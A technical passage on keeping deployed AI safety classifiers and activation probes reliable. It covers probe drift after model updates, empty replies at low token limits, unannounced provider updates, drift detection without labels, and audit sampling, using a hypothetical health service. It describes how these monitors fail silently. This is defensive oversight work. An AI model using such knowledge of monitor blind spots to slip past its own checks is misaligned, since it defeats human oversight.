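Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two chat models, altered the models in twelve ways and reran the unchanged probes. After quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 cases. After light fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and about one in seven cases ended with an AUC below 0.70.

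Probes for personal information were the most fragile. They had large losses in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate safe prompts from unsafe ones that resemble them. Duan retrained a sample of probes on the updated models, and the retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The updated models evidently still represented the distinctions the probes were trained to detect, but in different directions from the ones the old probes used. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern. Probes on one Qwen model lost roughly 8 to 10 points after the model was fine-tuned on refusals, but had no comparable loss from quantization alone.

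A probe can also fail while its AUC stays the same. AUC depends only on how messages rank against each other. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking doesn't change, but more harmless messages cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested for this failure with 16 public model updates, two of them also on a second dataset. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed through the update. In 10 of the 18 comparisons the false positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

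The false positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced its base model. At the higher rate, the health service would wrongly flag about 150,000 messages a day instead of 9,900. Recall also rose, from 40% to 79%, so the update had in effect lowered the threshold. The next release of the chat model had the opposite effect, cutting the false positive rate by about 95% and recall from 74% to 37%. A deployer might welcome the fall in complaints without realising that the probe now missed most violations.

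Eight of the ten increases were in the first half of the study, which mostly compared base models with their chat versions. Deployers more often replace one chat model with a newer one. Shire and Kim tested four such changes, and the false positive rate roughly doubled in one (Llama 3 to Llama 3.1), fell to nearly zero in another and changed little in the other two. Llama 3.1 also added a default block of text to every prompt, which may have caused some or all of the increase.

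It is unclear why Duan found large losses of AUC but Shire and Kim found almost none. One possible reason is that Duan's figures cover six layers of each model, while Shire and Kim's main results use the layer that worked best before the update. Either way, AUC alone is a poor test of whether a probe still works at its threshold. Shire and Kim describe another example. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) used AUC to judge that probes could be reused on later models, but on some of those models the probes flagged more of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

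### Cut-off messages and empty replies

Classifiers that work from text avoid this problem, but they still depend on the software that delivers the text. Suppose the health service shortens its classifier's maximum input to save money, and the software keeps only the beginning of a long message. A question a patient adds after a pasted discharge letter then never reaches the classifier.

A limit on output can stop a classifier from giving any verdict. A reasoning model writes hidden reasoning before its answer, and both count towards the limit on how many tokens it may produce. If the reasoning uses up the limit, the reply is empty. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a study mainly of drift detection, measured how often this happens when OpenAI's o3 has to rate the risk of a prompt from 0 to 1. For simple harmless prompts, the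 share of valid scores at a limit of $T$ tokens was close to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.173\,(T-46)}}$$

Half of the replies were valid at a limit of 46 tokens, and 90% at 59. By this formula, lowering the limit from 59 tokens to 40 would cut the share of valid scores from 90% to about 26%. The exact figures are uncertain because Leong tried only 10 to 20 prompts at each limit. At a limit of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned 0 valid scores out of 100. At 500 tokens, they returned 100, 100 and 99 valid scores, and separated harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly.

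The score then depends on what the software records for an empty reply. Leong's software recorded 1.0, the highest risk. As a result, 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous in an early test with a 16-token limit, and Leong at first suspected that their training was the cause. In a second run with a limit of at least 200 tokens, 9 of those 12 models gave harmless prompts an average score of 0.

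Suppose that a tenth of the health service's messages get an empty reply, spread evenly over violating and allowed messages:

| What the software does | Violations caught per day | False flags per day |
|---|---|---|
| Receives a score for every message | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Records empty replies as 1 | 9,100 | 107,910 |
| Records empty replies as 0 | 8,100 | 8,910 |

Staff would notice the first default within hours, because false flags rise elevenfold. The second could go unnoticed for months, because precision stays at 47.6% and total flags fall by only a tenth, which staff could easily mistake for a quiet week. Software should therefore record an empty reply as a missing score, then retry the message or send it to a reviewer.

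Empty replies may also be more common for violating messages. The model o3 needed about 117 tokens to return valid scores half the time on harmful prompts with attack text appended, though the extra text may explain some of the difference from harmless prompts. GPT-5 returned no valid score for any of ten such prompts, even in the second run.

### Updates that providers do not announce

A deployer that uses a model over a provider's *API*, the interface through which its software sends requests, may not learn that the model has changed. An update to the classifier changes its decisions directly, and an update to the chatbot changes the replies the classifier has to judge. For example, a provider might update the health service's chatbot so that every answer about painkillers ends with a list of dangerous doses. The policy allows this and users still ask the same questions, but a classifier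 that treats doses as a sign of harm would flag many more replies.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an ICML 2026 paper, reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers, seven of them model developers and six hosting companies. No provider's documentation showed an unbroken link from a published safety evaluation to the system that customers use. The documentation did not consistently identify the evaluated version, give customers a way to see which version was answering them, or explain which changes would lead to a new evaluation. The paper also reports tests in which behaviour varied over 30 days and between services hosting the same DeepSeek model. Without version information, the researchers could not determine the cause.

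Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, looked more closely at nine providers. All nine offered dated or numbered model names, but only five documented a name that always refers to the same version. Only two published a list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for instance, has offered "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind that name several times.

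A deployer can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed version where the provider offers one. A fixed version may not prevent changes to the provider's own safety classifiers, hidden instructions or rules for routing requests between models. Both audits measure what providers disclose. They show that customers would find it hard to trace a silent change, but not how often such changes happen.

### Version records and regression tests

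A deployer can investigate a sudden change much faster if it has logged, with each decision, the version of every component involved, including the classifier, the model it monitors, the prompt template, the policy text, the threshold, the length limits and the code that reads the score. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform that makes such records reliable by never altering a released component. Engineers add a new version beside the old one, can run it in the background on live requests, and can switch back immediately if it fails.

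Records of updates show what changed. To check whether a change matters, the deployer can run a *regression test*, which puts the same fixed set of messages through the classifier after every update. The test has to be repeated even if the classifier passed it before the update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues from a proof and experiments that tests of a model's visible responses can't reliably predict whether it will stay aligned after an update.

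*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends measuring the share of test messages on which the old and new versions decide differently:

$$\Pr\big[f_{\text{old}}(x) \neq f_{\text{new}}(x)\big]$$

Comparing the classifier's decisions on the same messages before and after an update needs no labels, and it can reveal changes that barely affect the error rate. Suppose an update changes 300 decisions out of 20,000, making 160 right answers wrong and 140 wrong answers right. The error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the 160 new mistakes may all concern the same topic. Someone still has to read those 300 messages, because a changed decision isn't necessarily a worse one.

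For probes, Shire and Kim recommend rescoring stored harmless prompts and counting how many cross the live threshold. In the first half of their study, which used 1,000 stored prompts, this check detected 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and raised no alarm in 89% of the others. A check based on AUC detected 2% of the cases. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% false positive rate, only about ten prompts cross the threshold at the start, so a larger set would give fewer false alarms. The deployer also needs stored violating messages to measure recall.

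| What changes | What to record | Test after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The model a probe depends on | Version of its weights and prompt template | False positive rate and recall on stored messages at the live threshold |
| The limit on input length | The limit, and how much text the software cuts from each message | Long messages with the violating request at the end |
| The limit on output tokens | The limit, and the number of missing scores | Share of stored messages that get a valid score |
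| A provider's hosted model | The exact version, if the provider reveals it | The same messages every day, to find changes in decisions or replies |

Hosted models can answer the same message differently from one run to the next, so the deployer should first run the set twice on the same day. If 0.5% of decisions differ between those runs, a 0.6% difference the next day is probably due to chance, but a 3% difference is worth investigating.

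The test messages must also pass through the same template, limits and score-reading code as live traffic. If engineers test a reasoning model with a limit of 500 tokens and the product allows only 16, the classifier can pass every test and still return no scores to the product.

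## Detecting drift without labels

A regression test reruns stored messages, so it can't show that users have started to send different ones. To detect that change, a deployer has to watch live traffic, which arrives without labels. If reviewers spent a minute on each of the health service's million daily messages, one day's traffic would take about 16,700 hours. In practice, they may see only the messages the classifier flagged. They may never get labels for the messages it passed, since a user who got help with something prohibited has no reason to complain. As Leong points out, a classifier whose accuracy drops from 95% to 80% gives no error signal.

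The flag rate is the easiest signal to track without labels, but it covers only messages that cross the threshold. Sandoval and Topcu note that a classifier's count of blocked messages doesn't change when it misses new harm. The full set of scores also shows changes below the threshold, such as a rise in messages that score 0.3. Embeddings can change even when scores don't, for example when users take up a new topic that the classifier treats as harmless.

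A deployer can also run a second classifier on the same messages and count how often the two disagree. Each disagreement is a mistake by one of them, so if the rate rises from 2% to 6%, at least one of them is now wrong on 3% or more of messages. But two classifiers that learned the same shortcut will make the same mistakes, and those won't show up as disagreements. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a disagreement-based monitor designed to ignore harmless changes, though its guarantees hold only under certain assumptions.

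### Comparing two windows of scores

The usual method compares a *reference window*, collected while the classifier was known to work, with a window of recent messages. Let $F(s)$ be the share of scores in a window that are at or below $s$. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance*, or KS distance, is the largest gap between the two windows at any score:

$$D = \max_s \big|F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{ref}}(s)\big|$$

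Suppose that each window holds 100 scores:

| Scores at or below | Reference window | Recent window | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 70 | 48 | 22 |
| 0.10 | 90 | 65 | 25 |
| 0.50 | 98 | 96 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 99 | 99 | 0 |

If the gap is no larger at any other score, $D$ is 0.25. For two windows of 100 from unchanged traffic, $D$ exceeds 0.19 only about one time in twenty, so the change is probably real. The flag rate at a threshold of 0.5 went from 2% to 4%, which could easily be chance.

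*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting shift on several datasets. The best method used statistical tests to compare two samples of an already trained classifier's outputs.

A short window can't detect a small change, however unusual the new messages are. If new messages make up a share $\varepsilon$ of traffic and their scores follow $G$, the recent distribution is $(1-\varepsilon)F_{\text{ref}} + \varepsilon G$. Apart from sampling noise, the distance is then

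$$D = \varepsilon \,\max_s \big|G(s) - F_{\text{ref}}(s)\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

With 4% new messages, $D$ is at most 0.04, far below the 0.19 that chance can produce in windows of 100 messages. Larger windows have less noise. With about 37,000 messages in each window, which the health service receives in under an hour, chance rarely produces a distance above 0.01. But a test that sensitive would also detect the ordinary difference between morning and evening users.

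### Comparing embeddings

An embedding has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so the messages have no single order to compare. *Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares similarities instead. It gives each pair of embeddings a similarity between 0 and 1, often

$$k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard estimate, from work by Gretton and colleagues in 2012. It uses three averages of $k$: $A_{\text{ref}}$ over all pairs of different messages in the reference window, $A_{\text{recent}}$ over all such pairs in the recent window, and $A_{\text{between}}$ over all pairs with one message from each window:

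$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = A_{\text{ref}} + A_{\text{recent}} - 2A_{\text{between}}$$

Suppose the averages are 0.60 within the reference window, 0.64 within the recent one and 0.58 between them. The estimate is $0.60 + 0.64 - 1.16 = 0.08$. If the traffic hadn't changed, all three averages would be about equal and the estimate would be close to zero. A deployer can learn how large the estimate can get by chance by randomly splitting the reference messages into two groups many times and computing the estimate for each split.

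Leong tried this on 120 streams of messages that changed partway through, and in every stream MMD raised an alarm on the first full window of new messages. False alarm rates ranged from 0% to 10% across four classifiers, but only 30 windows were tested for each, so 10% is three alarms. The test was also easy, because every window after the change contained only new messages.

### Adding up small changes

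A windowed test discards old evidence as the window moves on. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", keeps a running total instead. Let $x_t$ be today's measurement, expressed as the number of standard deviations above its usual average. The total is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. Subtracting $k$ each time makes the total drift back down in normal conditions, and the floor of zero stops a quiet month from cancelling a later rise.

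Suppose the health service averages 18,900 flags a day with a standard deviation of 400, and a lasting change adds 400 more. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, three days at 1.2, 0.1 and 1.7 standard deviations above the old average take the total to 0.7, 0.3 and 1.5. On average, the total grows by about 0.5 a day and sets off the alarm after roughly ten days. An alarm triggered by any single day more than three standard deviations above the old average would take about 44 days. If daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve, each rule gives a false alarm about once every two to three years.

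### False alarms from repeated tests

A test with a 5% false alarm rate is tolerable if someone runs it once. If the health service runs the test every day for a year, it should expect about 18 false alarms, and the chance of getting none is $0.95^{365}$, less than one in a hundred million. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) criticises common monitoring practice for this reason.

One remedy is to set the threshold using streams that contain no shift. The deployer runs ordinary traffic through the whole detector, records the highest value in each stream, and picks a threshold that few of these values exceed. This accounts for the number of tests and the overlap between successive windows. Leong set each threshold at the 97th percentile of the highest values from 50 streams, which is imprecise because it depends almost entirely on the top two values.

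The result also holds only for streams about as long as those Leong tested. The streams without shift had at most 500 messages. The health service receives that many in 43 seconds, so a 2% chance of a false alarm in every 500 messages would mean about 40 false alarms a day. The service would need to calibrate on much longer streams or monitor only a small sample of its traffic.

Another remedy limits false alarms over any length of time. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new score $x_t$ being above the usual average $\mu_0$:

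$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\big[1 + \lambda_t (x_t - \mu_0)\big]$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, kept small enough that the money never goes below zero. If the average hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units and setting off a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

The guarantee is easy to lose. The monitor must set each bet without using the current score, and one discarded version of Leong's code broke this rule. In a simulation with no shift, that version raised false alarms in 40% of streams, compared with 0.7% after the correction. The guarantee also requires the exact usual average, which a deployer can only estimate from past traffic. It covers only traffic that stays the same, while real traffic keeps changing in harmless ways.

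### Leong's test of four classifiers

Leong tested a KS monitor on four classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, and two small ones fine-tuned for the study, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 from one of five shifted collections. Leong ran each combination of classifier and collection with 20 random seeds at each of two window sizes, for 800 runs in total.

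The table shows the average number of new messages before an alarm, over both window sizes and successful runs only.

| Shifted collection | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Harmful prompts in Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Harmful passages in long harmless text | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
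| Public jailbreak prompts | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Harmful prompts with machine-generated suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Leong counted a run as successful only if the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm. By this standard, which Leong calls control-validated detection, the monitor succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. The monitor raised an alarm in every run, so the other 106 failed because of false alarms rather than missed shifts. The mean delay was 39.7 messages with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

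The delay depends on the pairing of classifier and shift. With Llama Guard, the delay was more than three times as long for Singlish as for the suffixes, while with DeBERTa it was slightly shorter for Singlish. A deployer can't assume that a delay measured on one classifier or one kind of shift will hold for another. It is less certain how much of the variation comes from the pairing. Leong estimates 18.6% among the successful runs, but the figure falls to 2% or 3% if the failed runs are counted as very long delays, an artificial way to treat false alarms.

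These results provide little evidence about whether a monitor can detect a loss of accuracy. Traffic switched from entirely harmless to mostly harmful in one step, which should change even a perfect classifier's scores greatly. The health service would notice the switch from the flag rate alone. The collections were also flawed because Leong's software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only the harmless part in 200 of the 300 long texts.

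The study is also a single-author preprint, and its latest version lists nineteen corrections. One fixed an error in the KS calculation. When Leong repeated all 800 runs, the success rate moved only from 86.6% to 86.8%, so the main figure seems sound as a measure of what the experiment tested. Several other comparisons no longer held, including a claim that the betting test detected small shifts better than KS.

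### Mixed traffic and small shifts

Leong's original reference prompts all came from one dataset. In a further test with DeBERTa, harmless traffic came from five sources, including programming questions, creative writing and long conversations. The KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. Real traffic could be harder to monitor, because Leong first removed the harmless prompts that DeBERTa had wrongly flagged, including 62% of the creative writing.

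Another simulation mixed a small, constant share of shifted messages into the stream. The KS test with a window of 100 needed a share of 20% to detect the shift in at least 80% of streams, which is roughly what we would expect from the limit $D \le \varepsilon$. CUSUM needed 4%, though it took about 930 messages to raise the alarm. At a share of 12%, CUSUM detected every shift after an average of 88 messages, while the KS test detected 55% of them after an average of 1,421.

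CUSUM's advantage is plausible, but the simulation favoured it. The shifted scores came from an artificial distribution, and each detector started at the exact moment of the shift. In two runs of nominally the same experiment on mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM's false alarm rate rose from 6.1% to 6.6% in one and reached 100% in the other. Leong could not reconcile the results and does not claim that CUSUM is reliable on such traffic.

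Even 4% is a large share for a service where violations are rare. At the health service, it would be 40,000 messages a day, four times the usual number of violations.

### Why an alarm need not mean more errors

The error rate is $Q(D)$, the share of traffic $Q$ that falls in the disagreement region $D$ (here $D$ is not the KS distance). A monitor reacts to a change anywhere in $Q$, but the error rate changes only if that share changes.

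Suppose an advertising campaign brings the health service 100,000 questions a day about vaccine appointments, replacing the same number of ordinary messages. The classifier scores them 0.05 instead of the usual 0.01 and correctly passes them all. A KS test with a large window would raise an alarm, yet the error rate would fall from 1.09% to 0.98%. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that tests on inputs can be too sensitive because they don't account for how well the model performs.

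Errors can also increase without triggering an alarm. Suppose 3,000 people a day start to ask for a sedative by a new nickname, and the classifier gives these requests the same low scores as harmless messages. Misses rise from 1,000 to about 4,000 a day, but the flag rate and the distribution of scores hardly change. An embedding monitor might detect the new requests, but it could also miss them because they make up only 0.3% of traffic. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that measures of overall change can miss a shift confined to one kind of harm.

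A change in policy, such as the ban on questions about foreign pharmacies, is even harder to detect. It doesn't change any score, embedding or flag, so no statistic computed from them can reveal the extra errors. The deployer knows when it revises its policy, but it gets no notice when a word changes meaning.

After an alarm, a deployer can train a simple classifier to tell recent messages from reference ones, then read the messages it most confidently identifies as recent. In the vaccine example, these would be the questions about appointments, and a few minutes' reading would show that the safety classifier handles them correctly. Rabanser and colleagues found that this approach tends to help in judging whether a shift is harmful.

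### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate the error rate itself from unlabelled messages. The simplest uses the classifier's scores. If a score is the true probability of a violation, a message that scores 0.01 and passes has a 1% chance of being misclassified, and one that scores 0.8 and gets flagged has a 20% chance. For 950 messages of the first kind and 50 of the second, the expected number of errors is $950 \times 0.01 + 50 \times 0.2 = 19.5$, an error rate of about 2%.

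This works only if the scores are calibrated on current traffic, but a deployer wants the estimate because traffic may have changed. When Sahoo and colleagues perturbed embeddings, for example, their classifier did no better than guessing, but its average confidence implied an accuracy of 73%.

Other methods make a different assumption. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence (ATC). *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) adds a check for unfamiliar inputs. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a separate model to predict errors and raise an alarm only if errors seem to have increased.

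| Method | How it estimates errors | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Averages the probability that each decision is wrong | Scores are calibrated on current traffic |
| ATC | Uses labelled data to find a confidence level such that the share of items below it equals the error rate, then measures that share on new traffic | The same confidence level still gives the right share |
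| Distance check | Counts messages far from the training data as errors and uses confidence for the rest | The classifier is wrong on unfamiliar messages, and confidence is reliable on familiar ones |
| Trained error estimator | Predicts which decisions are wrong | New mistakes resemble the ones it learned from |

If the vaccine questions were unlike anything in the training data, the distance check would count 100,000 correct decisions as errors, making its estimate too pessimistic. None of the four methods is reliable after concept shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that confidence-based methods are unreliable then because the classifier can stay confident in decisions that have become wrong.

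Garg and colleagues prove that if the classifier could be of any kind, unlabelled data can't determine its accuracy without an assumption about the type of shift. They also prove that a method which is right under covariate shift is wrong under prior shift. Suppose 10,000 messages a day read "how many of these would be fatal?" and the classifier passes them all, although 2,000 come from people who mean harm. If the total then rises to 12,000, nothing in the text shows how many of the extra messages come from people who mean harm.

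- Under covariate shift, the same fifth of them violate the policy, so the classifier misses 2,400.
- Under prior shift, violating messages have doubled and allowed ones have stayed about the same, so it misses 4,000.

The deployer sees the same 12,000 messages in both cases, but reviewers who read 200 of these conversations in full would find about 40 violations in the first case and 67 in the second.

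### Monitoring estimated errors

Sandoval and Topcu built a monitor that estimates a classifier's errors with two probes trained on its internal state. The classifier in their monitoring tests was Llama Guard 3. One probe estimates the chance that a message the classifier passed is a violation, and the other estimates the chance that a message it flagged is allowed. The training labels came from a language model that applied a written policy, so the monitor needs labels for training but not afterward. It counts the verdicts that the probes score as doubtful and, much like CUSUM, accumulates evidence that the count has risen.

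They tested their monitor by adding one new category of harm at a time to ordinary traffic, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They compared the monitor with a KS test on the classifier's scores and an alarm based on ATC. They set every threshold to allow false alarms in at most 30% of streams without drift.

| Monitor | Shifts detected | Median share of new harm at the alarm | False alarms in 90 streams without drift |
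|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated errors | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 |
| KS on scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 |
| ATC | not reported | not reported | 90 |

The error-based monitor detected drift only about 1,200 messages sooner than KS and raised more false alarms, so this is weak evidence that estimating errors detects drift better than comparing scores. Estimating errors also helps show whether misses or false flags are rising, because it gives separate counts for passed and flagged messages. Even without drift, the share of low-confidence items was 7.3% in the live stream, compared with 6.1% in the data used to set ATC's threshold. ATC failed because this small difference was enough to set off every alarm.

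The shifts were simulated, and all ten categories mainly produced misses. In a longer test, Sandoval and Topcu introduced several categories one after another and added each to the monitor's reference traffic once they had dealt with it. Two later categories, fraud and material harm, then raised no alarm, because the reference traffic already contained so much harmful content that they barely changed the counts. Only an alarm triggered labelling, so no sample from either category was labelled, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the lack of an alarm was harmless.

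## Estimating the error rate from human-labelled samples

A monitor without labels can detect changes in traffic, but it can't measure the error rate, which also depends on what the deployer wants. Scores and embeddings don't record that, so people have to judge live messages under the current policy. Older labels are unsuitable if the policy has changed since, as it did for the health service's naloxone questions.

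An *audit sample* is a set of live messages that the deployer draws with known probabilities and has people label under the current policy. The deployer can use these probabilities to estimate the error rate across all traffic from the sample. The "near-moderated" Bluesky posts that Majumdar and colleagues judged are not an audit sample, because most unlabelled posts had no chance of selection.

### Why misses cost more to measure than false flags

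On an ordinary day, the health service's classifier flags 18,900 messages, of which 9,000 violate the policy. If reviewers label a random sample of 500 flagged messages, at a minute each, they need just over eight hours and can estimate precision to within about 4.4 percentage points.

The classifier also passes 981,100 messages, of which 1,000 violate the policy. A uniform sample of 10,000 takes 167 hours to label and contains about 10 misses. When a count of rare events comes out at 10, the 95% interval for its long-run average runs from 4.8 to 18.4. Each miss in the sample stands for 98 in the day's traffic, so the true number could be anywhere from about 470 to 1,800, and recall lies between

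$$\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 1{,}800} \approx 83\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 470} \approx 95\%$$

(The 9,000 is also an estimate, but the uncertainty from labelling 500 flagged messages moves recall by only about one point either way.)

This interval is too wide to show a modest decline quickly. If recall fell from 90% to 85%, the next sample would contain about 15 misses instead of 10. But about 9% of samples would contain 15 or more even if recall had stayed at 90%.

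Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many randomly sampled items must be labelled to estimate a rate to within 20% of its value with 95% confidence. It takes 9,508 labels for a rate of 1% and 95,941 for a rate of 0.1%. For the health service, about 94,000 labels would narrow the interval for recall to 88–92%.

They did this work because the Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining the term. Even a poor filter can have high accuracy in the literal sense. In a simulation on 1.7 million news comments, their simple keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate although it caught only a third of the toxic comments.

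### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

A deployer can learn more from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily among messages that scored just below the threshold, or in a group it suspects, such as long messages or a new language. The sample then contains too many misses, and weighting corrects for this. If message $i$ has probability $\rho_i$ of entering the sample, and $y_i$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of misses is

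$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\rho_i}$$

A miss that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts as four misses. The estimate is right on average because each miss is selected with probability $\rho_i$ and adds $1/\rho_i$ when it is, so its average contribution is 1. This holds even if the scores that guided the sampling were poor, as long as every message had some chance of selection. If the service sampled only messages that scored above 0.1, its estimate would leave out every miss that scored 0.1 or less.

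Suppose 20,000 of the passed messages scored near the threshold and include 800 misses, while the other 961,100 scored low and include 200. Reviewers label 5,000 messages from each group, or *stratum*.

| | Near the threshold | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Passed messages | 20,000 | 961,100 |
| Misses among them | 800 | 200 |
| Misses in the sample, on average | 200 | 1.04 |
| Weight of each | 4 | 192 |
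| Standard error of the estimated misses | 48 | 196 |

The combined standard error is $\sqrt{48^2 + 196^2} \approx 202$, compared with 313 for a uniform sample of 10,000. But 94% of the variance comes from the low-score stratum, where each miss found adds 192 to the estimate. About a third of samples would contain no low-scoring misses and would give an estimate of about 800 misses in total and recall near 92%. A sample with three low-scoring misses would give about 1,380 and 87%.

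The best allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to $N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $N_h$ is its size and $p_h$ its miss rate. Here that is about 2,200 labels near the threshold and 7,800 among the low scores. The low-score stratum gets most of the labels, even though reviewers find almost nothing there, because it is 48 times as large and a small error in its rate becomes a large error in the total. With this split, the standard error falls to 176 and the interval for recall runs from about 87% to 93%. A uniform sample would need about 32,000 labels to be as precise.

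A deployer doesn't know the miss rates beforehand, so Wei and colleagues recommend first labelling a small pilot sample in each stratum. In their simulations, good stratification cut the number of labels needed by up to half. They estimated a reduction of 15% to 42% when measuring how thoroughly moderators removed personal attacks from six Reddit communities.

Their Reddit results also show how easily an audit can overstate its certainty. The researchers labelled 400 visible comments per community, 50 in each of eight strata. For r/legaladvice they put the rate of personal attacks at 1.5%, which is six comments, and reported recall of 84% with an interval of 81% to 86%. Six comments can't support an interval that narrow. Even if all six fell in one stratum, which is the most favourable case, the rate would be uncertain by about 1.1 points either way and recall could be anywhere from 75% to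 95%. (They also had to count every removal as correct, so their recall figures are upper limits.)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily weighted-sampling system that Pinterest had run for more than a year. The system estimates the share of views that go to violating content, not a classifier's recall. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from the platform's enforcement models, plus a small constant so that every item can be selected. A language model then labels the sample. Including the risk score in the weighting put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can detect a weekly change in prevalence of 5% to 6.5% relative to its usual level.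 The company does not disclose the prevalence levels.

Sampling high-scoring items too heavily makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, Dobi and colleagues sampled by the fourth power of the score. Violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as when they sampled by the score itself, because a few low-scoring items had very large weights. By a standard measure, the effective sample size was about 100.

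Averaging over a week also helps. Under the formula Pinterest uses for planning, the health service would have an 80% chance of detecting a week-to-week fall in recall from 90% to about 87%. This assumes that daily sampling errors are independent, and it would take 10,000 well-allocated labels a day, which is full-time work for about 20 reviewers.

### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

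A language model can label far more messages than reviewers can, but when violations are rare, even a low false positive rate can distort an estimate based on its labels alone. Suppose the health service has a model label its passed messages, and the model finds every miss but wrongly marks one allowed message in a thousand as a violation. The estimate would be about 2,000 misses a day instead of 1,000, and recall would appear to be 82%.

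Pinterest checks its model against human labels, but it publishes the uncorrected violation rate as long as the model's false positive rate is below about a tenth of that rate. False positives could therefore make up as much as about a tenth of the measured violations. This error matters less for tracking a trend, as long as the model's error rates stay the same.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses human labels to correct the model's estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for the estimate $\hat{\theta}$ of an average, where $m$ is the model's label and $y$ the reviewer's:

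$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m(\tilde{x}_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[m(x_i) - y_i\big]$$

The first term is the model's estimate from $N$ messages that only the model labelled. The second is the model's average error on $n$ messages that reviewers also labelled. Suppose the model marks 0.13% of 200,000 passed messages as violating. In another sample of 10,000, it marks 13 and reviewers mark 10, so it overstates the rate by 0.03 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 0.10%.

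The 95% interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{m-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_m}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{m-y}$ is the variance of the model's error and $\sigma^2_m$ the variance of its labels. Because $n$ is much smaller than $N$, the first term usually dominates. For a rare violation, it is close to the share of messages on which model and reviewer disagree, divided by $n$. The model therefore helps only if disagreements are rarer than the violations themselves.

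The table applies this to the health service. Reviewers label 10,000 items chosen at random, and a model that finds 80% of the misses labels another 200,000. The reviewers' labels alone would estimate the daily misses to within about 610.

| Model's false positive rate | Margin with full weight on the model | Margin with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | ±360 | ±350 |
| 0.05% | ±530 | ±450 |
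| 0.1% | ±690 | ±500 |

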